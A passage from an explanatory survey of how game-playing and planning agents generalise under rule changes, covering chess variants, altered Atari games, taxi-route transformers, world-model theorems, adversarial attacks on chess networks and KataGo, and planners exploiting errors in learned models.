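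In Horde, the network finished last. White has an army of pawns and must checkmate Black, who has the usual pieces and must capture all of White's. Against Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants, the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. Horde slightly favours Black, which may explain part of the difference, but the network's training also helped it as Black because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too. The network could not learn Black's new goal, because its input describes only the board and its weights stayed fixed. It would presumably do far worse in a variant where playing as in the ordinary game leads to defeat, such as misère tic-tac-toe.

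The 2026 version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, also concludes that the network follows rules more reliably than it adapts its strategy. This may be partly because good strategy varies so much between games with similar rules. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan had agents with different strategic preferences play each other in seven chess variants. Of the 11 preferences they measured, 6 helped in some variants and hurt in others.

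Unlike Chess960 and Horde, atomic chess changes captures so that they also destroy the surrounding pieces. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, built a test from positions where habits from ordinary chess conflict with this rule. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* used positions of this kind to measure how much Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two language models that have since been superseded, reduced their chances of winning with the moves they chose. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under ordinary rules, although the prompt stated the new rule. The problem did not show up when positions were not selected for this conflict, because ordinary habits often work in atomic chess too.

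### Atari games made easier

A lower score on a new game is weak evidence of what an agent had learned, because the new game may be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore mostly tested agents on easier versions of Atari games. They made these versions with their toolkit, HackAtari, which edits the game's memory during play, for example to freeze an object or remove an enemy. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and none had trained on the altered one. For comparison, 128 people played an original game and then its altered version.

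Pong is the clearest example of agents relying on a shortcut that fails when the game changes. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is usually level with the ball. Earlier research found that agents use this paddle to judge where the ball is. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. The ball moves by the same rules as before, but DQN, a standard agent that learns the value of each action, went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15.

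The table gives scores before and after each change for DQN, for PPO and IMPALA, which learn a policy more directly, and for people.

| Game and alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stop drifting | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
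| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Boxing: the player's character turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In the other games, the shortcut has to be inferred. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and some agents may have learned to wait for each car to pass, which never happens when the cars are stopped. In Frostbite, jumps timed for a drifting floe would presumably miss a stationary one. The aim in Kangaroo is to reach a lost joey, but Blüml and colleagues observe that agents preferred to fight enemies, and with no enemies they scored almost nothing. The colour change in Boxing does not affect the rules or the positions,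 so the agents must have been relying on colour. Agents that receive objects' outlines or positions instead of raw pixels mostly coped with colour changes, but many still failed when the gameplay changed.

In Freeway, DQN's policy loss is larger than its drop in score. When the cars were stopped, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0, but people averaged 36. The best policy for the altered game therefore scores at least 36, so DQN's policy loss is at least 36 points.

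Some agents did well after a change. DQN's score in the shooting game StarGunner rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when one type of enemy stopped moving. IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average across the altered games, though its performance dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

The comparison with people is imperfect. People always played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of the original, so part of their improvement was probably ordinary practice. They could also adapt during the 15-minute test, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The example player instructions that Blüml and colleagues reproduce also state that all the cars have stopped. In Pong, the people were beginners who still lost heavily, so the altered game only brought DQN and PPO down to roughly the beginners' level.

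None of the agents in the table has a forward model, so the scores measure how badly an old policy fits a new game. They don't show what the networks had represented about the game.

### Taxi routes with forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southwest. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time when given new pairs of origin and destination.

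The researchers then replaced some of each network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones, always keeping the destination reachable. The streets stayed the same, so the networks faced an unfamiliar situation under the old rules. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
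| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A single detour was probably enough to make most of the shortest-route network's affected routes invalid. Replacing 1% of its turns lowered the share of valid routes by 30 percentage points. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so a 1% replacement rate would affect about a third of routes. This network had only seen efficient routes, so it may never have learned to track its position after a wasted turn. Random walks contain many wasted turns, but only 51% of the random-walk network's routes were valid when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

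The same pattern appeared in Othello. After forced moves, a network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Vafa and colleagues blame the detour failures on incoherent maps. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. But a network with a correct map could produce the same errors if it tracked its position incorrectly.

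Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found that this had mostly happened. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network also knew the streets, they inserted the representation of one intersection, fed in a legal turn, and checked which other intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also found a representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

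The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. When the signal for the taxi's current intersection is weak, the signal for another can become stronger, and the network then outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection but may be illegal at the real one. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with similar representations usually allow the same turns. Networks trained on Othello also tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

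Repeated detours disrupted the network's representations by leaving the taxi far from its destination late in the route. A forced turn in itself was no more disruptive than any other turn. Only 0.1% of training positions were both at least 60 turns into a route and at least 20 turns from the destination, and the position signal was much weaker there. Strengthening this signal or suppressing competing ones made illegal turns less likely. Training on more street data might therefore do little to improve this network, because its main weakness is tracking the taxi's position.

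The shortest-route network may well have had a worse map. Vafa and colleagues tested whether each network recognised continuations that are valid from one position but not from another. The random-walk network recognised nearly all of them, and the shortest-route network only 20%. The training objective may matter as well as the routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on the random walks with a different objective, and the map reconstructed from that network looked closer to the real one.

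### What robust performance implies about an agent's model

The taxi and Othello results suggest that varied training helps a network cope with unfamiliar situations. Two theorems show that if an agent performs well across many changes or goals, its behaviour must contain a model of the environment.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the earlier theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They describe the environment with a causal model, which shows which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. A change to the environment is an intervention on some of these variables, such as fixing one at a set value. The agent has a policy for each change in a large set, and each policy's expected utility is within δ of the best possible. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects utility directly, without first changing other variables, and that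 no single decision rule is best under every change. For almost all such environments, the policies determine an approximate causal model of the variables that influence utility. This model is exact if δ is 0.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. When two interventions are mixed, so that one happens with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, the agent switches at some value of q. At that value, the two decisions must have equal expected utility. Since the utility function is known, this gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Repeating the procedure with other interventions recovers the causal model.

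Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions;
- the transition probabilities never change, and the agent observes the full state;
- the agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, possibly with alternatives, and achieves it with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

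The agent's choices then give an estimate of every transition probability. For small δ and large n, the error is on the order of δ/√n + 1/n, so the estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable (smaller δ) or can handle longer goals (larger n).

This proof also relies on either-or choices. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when the agent turns the handle. The agent must turn it 100 times, and it first presses one of two buttons to choose its goal, either "the door opens at most k times" or "the door opens more than k times". A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. It switches when k is near 30, so an observer who sees only its button presses can estimate the probability as 30/100. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, but more attempts reduce this error.

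Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from trained agents that broke the third assumption and could be very good at some goals but fail completely at others. However, they prove that the method cannot work for an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can behave optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

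An agent that stays near-optimal under a wide range of changes therefore cannot be relying on shortcuts alone. If its policies don't contain enough information to work out the causal model, it must do badly after at least one of those changes. The theorems don't show how an agent could acquire this information, or that varied training will provide it.

The 2024 and 2025 theorems imply much less about an agent trained on a single set of rules. A lookup table could play tic-tac-toe perfectly and still be useless at the misère version, where three in a row loses. The chess transformer takes no goal as input, so an observer cannot offer it the choices that the 2025 proof requires. Chess also breaks that proof's first assumption, because captures are permanent and many positions can never recur in the same game. Even an agent that meets every assumption of the 2025 theorem has a model only of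 the current rules, since the theorem assumes that they never change. The 2024 theorem allows changes, but it assumes that the agent already has a good policy for each one.

An agent that has a model in this sense may also be unable to update it. An observer extracts the model by giving the agent many carefully chosen goals, and the agent may have no separate component that a planner could consult or correct after a rule change.

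The 2025 guarantee is weakest for rare transitions. If a transition's true probability is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.02, the absolute error is small, but the estimate is 20 times the true value. An agent can therefore be competent at a wide range of goals and still be badly wrong about situations that almost never arise unless an opponent deliberately causes them.

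## How an opponent finds and uses the gaps: chess and Go

An opponent can steer a game toward rare positions that an agent handles badly and that ordinary tests seldom include. Researchers have used this approach to make chess networks break the rules and to beat Go programs that are much stronger than any human. In nearly all of these games the agent played under rules it had trained on, so its failures came from gaps in what it had learned.

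### Forcing a chess network into an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested networks that learn chess from lists of moves, as Othello-GPT learned Othello. They call a network sound if its chosen move m(s) is in the set of legal moves W(s) for every legal sequence of moves s that leaves at least one legal move. Because the definition covers every such sequence, a sample of correct moves cannot prove soundness, though a single illegal move disproves it.

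A network can be sound without knowing all the rules. One that never castled could still be sound, because it needs only one legal move per turn. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard because earlier theoretical work shows that soundness is achievable in principle, but that no learner can always recover a complete set of rules from examples alone.

They trained 24 networks, combining six collections of games with four training objectives. Three collections contain random legal games, and the other three contain games played by people or chess engines. Some networks learned to predict the next move, and others learned to spread their probability evenly over the legal moves. Each of these two objectives also had a second version, in which they trained a probe to predict the board from the network's activations.

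In each test the attacker plays White and the network plays Black, starting from a ten-move opening taken from the network's training games. For each of its legal moves, the attacker checks how much probability the network would give to the most likely illegal reply. It then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The attack succeeds if the network's top choice is ever illegal, which includes declaring the game over when it isn't.

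For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity used four simpler opponents. One plays at random, one plays the moves to which the network assigns the highest probability, and one plays those with the lowest probability, as in the forced detours on taxi routes. The fourth tries to make the probe output the wrong board state. The table shows how often each opponent made a next-move network break a rule.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary tests | Random opponent | Likeliest moves | Least likely moves | Misleading the probe | Seeking an illegal reply |
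|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95% | 42% | 95% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85% | 41% | 84% | 78% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67% | 17% | 52% | 54% | 97% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 11% | 29% | 7% | 6% | 39% |

In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. None of the 24 networks is sound, and the strongest attack succeeded in nearly every game against most of them.

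A rough calculation shows how such a small error rate can lead to failure in most games. The network trained on 10 million random games chooses an illegal move in about one in 700 positions. Each turn, the attacker can inspect about 30 next positions, one for each of its legal moves. If errors were spread evenly, the attacker would find an error on about 4% of its turns, and in about 95% of games that lasted 70 turns.

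### Why the Lichess network looked safer

The Lichess network has almost the same error rate in ordinary tests, yet the strongest attack succeeded against it in only about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it keeps games close to familiar positions because it learned to predict good moves, not just legal ones. The attacker probably also has fewer moves to work with. Against a random opponent, the Lichess network's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games, presumably because the Lichess network checkmates weak opponents.

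To remove the network's advantage in familiar positions, the researchers started games from random legal openings that were not in the training data. The attack's success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Most of these openings were also longer than the familiar ones, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase. Even an opponent playing at random made the network break a rule in 50% of games after 60 random moves, up from 11% after familiar openings.

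Some of the failures are weak evidence of whether a network knows how the pieces move. About half of the strongest attack's successes against the network trained on 10 million random games came from the network wrongly predicting that the game had ended. The Lichess network broke a rule in 43% of games when it played both sides. Many of these failures were probably premature endings too, since 70% of its training games stop early, mostly by resignation.

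Game length caused another kind of failure. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that point, although the rules of chess do not change there. This was most common in networks trained to spread probability over all legal moves. Under attack, these networks survived longer than next-move networks but still failed in most games, often near or beyond the 150-move limit. Their high failure rates therefore understate how well they knew the rules over ordinary game lengths.

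The results also held for another type of network and when the networks did not always play their top choice. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more networks with the LLaMA architecture, and these were even less sound. When the original networks chose at random among their most likely continuations, the strongest attack's success rate against the Lichess network rose to 65%.

### Whether the moves depend on the board that probes read

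In Othello-GPT, editing the board that probes read from the network's activations changes the moves it predicts. There was little evidence of this link in the chess networks. The opponent that tried to mislead the probe made it misread more squares, but this was a poor way to cause illegal moves. It caused them in 6% of games against the Lichess network, fewer than an opponent playing at random did.

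Training the probe together with the network did not help either. It raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to nearly 100% for the network trained on 10 million random games, but the strongest attack still succeeded in 98% of games. When the opponent that targets the probe did force an illegal move from this network, the move was also illegal on the probe's board 95% of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which small change to each network's final activations would most improve its move prediction, and which would most improve the probe's reading of the board. The two changes were almost at right angles in every network, so improving the prediction would barely affect the reading, and vice versa. They conclude that the board read by the probe has little or no causal role in most of the networks.

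This evidence is weaker than that from the Othello edits, because nobody changed the internal board to see what the network would do. The probes also read only the last layer, where a network may already have turned the board into a move. The chess networks could still use a board in earlier layers. In Othello-GPT, replacing the board worked best before the layer where probes read it most accurately. The results do show that a network can make illegal moves even when a probe reads its board accurately.

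### What KataGo knows about the rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, after White receives extra points for moving second.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses this output to decide which continuations to explore and how good they look. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move.

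Unlike the chess networks, KataGo has a perfect forward model of the board. The exact rules of Go are built in, so its search never predicts a wrong board or makes an illegal move. But it had to learn, by playing against itself, which positions are good and which moves a strong player would make. An opponent can exploit errors in either judgement.

Go has several rule sets, and KataGo trained on many of them. The rule sets differ in how players score the board, whether players may capture their own stones, and how endless repetition is prevented. The program gives these settings to the network as an input, so switching between them is less demanding than in MetaOthello, where the network had to infer the game from the moves. KataGo had also already learned to play under each setting, so switching is not a rule change in the sense used here.

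Scoring is the hardest part to automate. When people finish a game, they usually agree on which stones are "dead", which means their owner could not save them if play continued, and remove them before counting. A program needs a fixed procedure. KataGo's documentation describes one for Japanese-style rules, with two extra phases after the main game. The second phase compensates players for each move they make, so they can capture dead stones without losing points. Under area scoring, KataGo's other main system, the program counts the board as soon as the main game ends.

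The documentation also records a small rule change. Around the start of 2021, KataGo's developer corrected how the program handles a rare pattern of repeated captures under Japanese-style rules. Networks trained before the correction may still evaluate these positions incorrectly in the new program. Players need to update the network as well as the program, because correcting the program's rules does not change what the network learned under the old ones.

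### Training an attacker against a frozen opponent

In self-play, both sides improve together. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead kept KataGo frozen and trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but could not see its weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

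The attacker searches ahead much as KataGo does. KataGo's search models its opponent as playing like KataGo, but the attacker's search takes a move from KataGo's own network whenever it is KataGo's turn. This lets the attacker look for lines that would be terrible against a sensible opponent but work against KataGo. The attacker learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

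A new attacker would lose nearly every game against the full version of KataGo and learn little, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weak version. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

This resembles the method Timbers and colleagues used to estimate exploitability. Their attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. The KataGo results, like theirs, give only a lower bound on exploitability.

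### The passing attack and the dispute over scoring

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, which made it about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker was otherwise a weak player, and even amateurs beat it.

The attacker secures a small corner of the board and scatters weak stones across the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo could capture most of these stones but passes, as if capturing them were unnecessary. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Under the scoring rules used, the attacker gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for territory that still contains enemy stones.

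The first published version of the research, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, relied on this attack. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, several Go players objected that KataGo had played correctly and lost only because of an artificial way of counting. Under any rules that people normally use, the scattered stones are dead and KataGo wins easily.

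Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. These were the most common rules in its training, and the network receives the rule settings as an input. KataGo has an option to pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents, but the researchers had switched it off.

Some critics pointed out that KataGo's training rules did not always require a player to capture dead stones. This exception applies only in territory that the opponent could not take even with unlimited moves in a row, and KataGo's territory in the published examples did not qualify. After checking this definition, one critic withdrew the claim that KataGo had trained under different rules. Another participant noted that KataGo stops passing when it searches further, which suggests its early pass was a mistake and not just a result of different rules.

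The reply answers the objection that the researchers made KataGo play a different game. But the attack's practical importance still depends on the scoring rules, because KataGo would win with the same final board under the rules people normally use. A policy that is safe from exploitation under one set of scoring rules can therefore lose nearly every game under another.

Even under the computer rules, the weakness appears only when KataGo's network plays with little or no search. A search that tries two passes in a row reaches a finished game, which the program can score exactly. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the attacker won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search in full and only 15% when it did not. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts the attack's limit at around this amount of search.

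One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that this makes the attack unimportant, because the network is only meant to suggest moves for the search, and training it on positions that almost never occur might weaken it in other positions. That is a reasonable defence of KataGo's design where the passing attack is concerned, but the next attack also worked against a program with plenty of search.

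### The cyclic attack

To stop the passing attack, Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The passing attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The prohibition also created a weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the correct choice is to pass, which the modified KataGo could not do.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the modified program, and this attacker found a different strategy. It builds a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring, then captures all of it at once. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

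The strategy also beat ordinary KataGo, which did not have the restriction on passing. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting at which KataGo can need more than an hour per move on good home hardware. More search therefore helps KataGo but does not solve the problem, probably because the search relies on the network's faulty evaluations to choose which continuations to explore.

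These losses do not depend on the scoring convention, because the attacker captures a large group of KataGo's stones under the ordinary rules of Go. The rules had not changed between training and the attack.

Both attacks win close to 100% of their games, but the second was much harder to find than the passing attack. Finding it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, over 100 times as much as finding the passing attack. Once somebody has found a strategy, though, other people may be able to copy it with almost no effort.

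Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the cyclic strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. In an analysis on *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine describes a typical game in which the attacker plays so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeds 90% by move 9. KataGo then falls into a trap that a person would easily see.

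Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without practicing against either. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it could hardly have beaten these programs by playing well. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading programs.

Self-play seems a likely reason for the gap. KataGo trains against itself, and neither side has a reason to play the poor moves that set up the trap, so these positions may rarely come up in training and KataGo may not learn to evaluate them. Idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training does not guarantee this. The LessWrong discussion quotes a critic who called this failure of simple self-play textbook material. Wang and colleagues replied that most machine-learning experts they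 consulted had expected the attack to fail.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its activations on a position containing a closed ring with those on a position where changing one stone broke the ring. The activations were similar until layer 26, where a few channels differed sharply. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels, which suggests that they are involved in the mistake but doesn't show what they compute.

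### Attempts to fix KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against updated versions, and it started winning again with a slightly different form of the strategy.

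In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows the attacks that beat each defence and includes the earlier result from May 2023.

| Defence | Successful attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | Original attacker after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
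| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic attacker after more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
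| Different type of network | Cyclic attacker after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that more search reduced the cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo, from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Wu then added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Its ring was larger and more elongated, which makes little difference to a person defending against it.

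The gift attack showed that KataGo had a gap besides the one the cyclic strategy exploits. The attack took 6% as much computation as KataGo's training and beat a version with 512 visits, well above the 64 at which that version becomes superhuman. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes how the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo then tries to capture one stone in return, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board. The attacker uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had seemed dead, which turns the game around.

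The attack depends partly on which version of the repetition rule the game uses. The version in these games forbids any repeat of an earlier board. Another version forbids a repeat only if the same player is about to move as when the board first occurred. That version would presumably allow KataGo's recapture, because the attacker would move next, whereas KataGo was about to move the first time.

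However, the rules had not changed for KataGo. It had trained with this kind of repetition rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Offering them was therefore already an error, which the repetition rule made much worse.

Tseng and colleagues designed the second defence to anticipate new attacks. Starting from the 2022 version of KataGo, they alternated between training the program against the current attacker and training the attacker against the improved program. In training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, it could beat all the earlier attackers, usually in more than 95% of games when it had enough search.

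The final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using 26% as much computation as the defended program. The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. With less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, but had not removed the weakness.

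All the attackers from these rounds used a ring of stones, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. KataGo had to learn to defend against each variation, while people can defend against all of them in much the same way. KataGo had apparently learned something narrower than the general idea that such a ring can be captured.

The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might use a local method to judge whether a group can survive, one that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, the program was about as strong as the best human players.

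The new program still lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker that had trained against it, and 2.5% to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. The weakness therefore does not require convolution, although a much larger transformer or another design might avoid it. The researchers consider self-play a more likely cause, since it gives a program little incentive to explore unusual strategies.

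KataGo could learn to beat any particular attacker with fairly little computation, but finding the next attack took much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to discover attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest letting the program keep learning after release, so that an attacker could no longer practise against a frozen copy.

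## How a planner exploits the errors of its own model

KataGo lost to an opponent trained to find positions that KataGo misjudged. An agent that plans with a learned forward model can reach states that its model misjudges even without an opponent, because its planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted return. A plan can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its return, and the prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

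### Why planners favour overestimated plans

Suppose plans A, B and C would actually return 10, 9 and 8. The model's prediction for each plan is off by 3 points, and each error is equally likely to be upward or downward, independently of the others. The model therefore has no bias toward any plan, but the planner always takes the highest prediction:

| Plans the model overestimates | Chance | Plan chosen | Predicted return | Actual return |
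|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, and possibly others | 1/2 | A | 13 | 10 |
| B but not A | 1/4 | B | 12 | 9 |
| Only C | 1/8 | C | 11 | 8 |
| None | 1/8 | A | 7 | 10 |

On average, the planner chooses a plan with a predicted return of 11.75 and an actual return of 9.5. The model gap is therefore 2.25, whereas it would average zero for a plan picked at random. The policy loss is only 0.5 because all three plans are good. If C actually returned −20 and the model overestimated it by 35, the planner would choose C and lose 30 points compared with A.

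Comparing more plans makes the model more likely to overestimate the chosen one. With ten plans whose actual returns differ by less than 6 points, and the same 3-point errors, this happens in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Searching longer, or training a policy on more imagined experience, has much the same effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong once a policy optimises against it.

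### How far off a predicted return can be

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the model gap for any policy. Let ε be the model's largest L1 error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state. If a door opens 70% of the time and the model predicts 69.5%, the L1 error is 0.005 for "opens" plus 0.005 for "stays shut", or 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that predicts rewards correctly,

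|J(π, M̂) − J(π, M)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

At each step, the model puts at most ε/2 of its probability on the wrong next states. At worst, being in a wrong state loses the whole remaining return, 1/(1 − γ). This can happen at every step, and adding up the discounted steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). The γ in the numerator is there because a wrong transition affects rewards only from the next step onward.

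For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 49.5, and the largest possible return is 100. In principle, an error as small as the one about the door could therefore make a predicted return wrong by about half the largest possible return.

This bound is too pessimistic because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. With ε = 0.1, it allows an error of 495 when the maximum return is 100. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) track how much probability the model and the environment still share after each step. Their bound is 33.1 for ε = 0.01 and 83.2 for ε = 0.1, and they prove that no tighter one is possible. A simple environment reaches the bound for ε = 0.01. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step, but at each step it has a 0.5% chance of falling into a state where it receives no further reward. A model that leaves out this risk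 predicts a return of 100, but the actual return is 66.9.

Policy loss depends on the model's errors about two plans, the chosen one and the best one, so its limit is twice the limit on the error for a single plan, or 66.2 here.

Both bounds depend on the model's worst error anywhere, which is hard to measure. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also gives a version that uses the average error on the training data. This version needs a second term, which grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. A planner creates this difference when it finds a plan that nobody has tried.

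A rule change can immediately raise ε to its maximum. Suppose a door handle that always worked now does nothing. The model puts all the probability on the wrong next state, so ε is 2, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Lobel and Parr's bound on the loss is then 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing. The actual loss might still be zero if no good plan goes through the door.

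Changing only the rewards does not change ε. The full simulation lemma has a separate term for reward errors, equal to the largest error divided by 1 − γ. If the model's reward is wrong by 0.1 at every step, predicted returns can be off by 10 at γ = 0.99.

### The monsters that stopped firing

The best-known example of a planner exploiting its own model comes from the second experiment in *World Models*. Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

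They trained the model much as they had for car racing, on 10,000 games played at random, but this one also predicted whether the agent would die. A controller with 1,088 parameters could therefore learn to survive inside the model instead of the actual game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters in the model from firing during some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move so that it vanished. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They think this access made it easier for the controller to find movements that pushed the model into states where its predictions were wrong.

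To fix this, they made the model more random. At each step, the model gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
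| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
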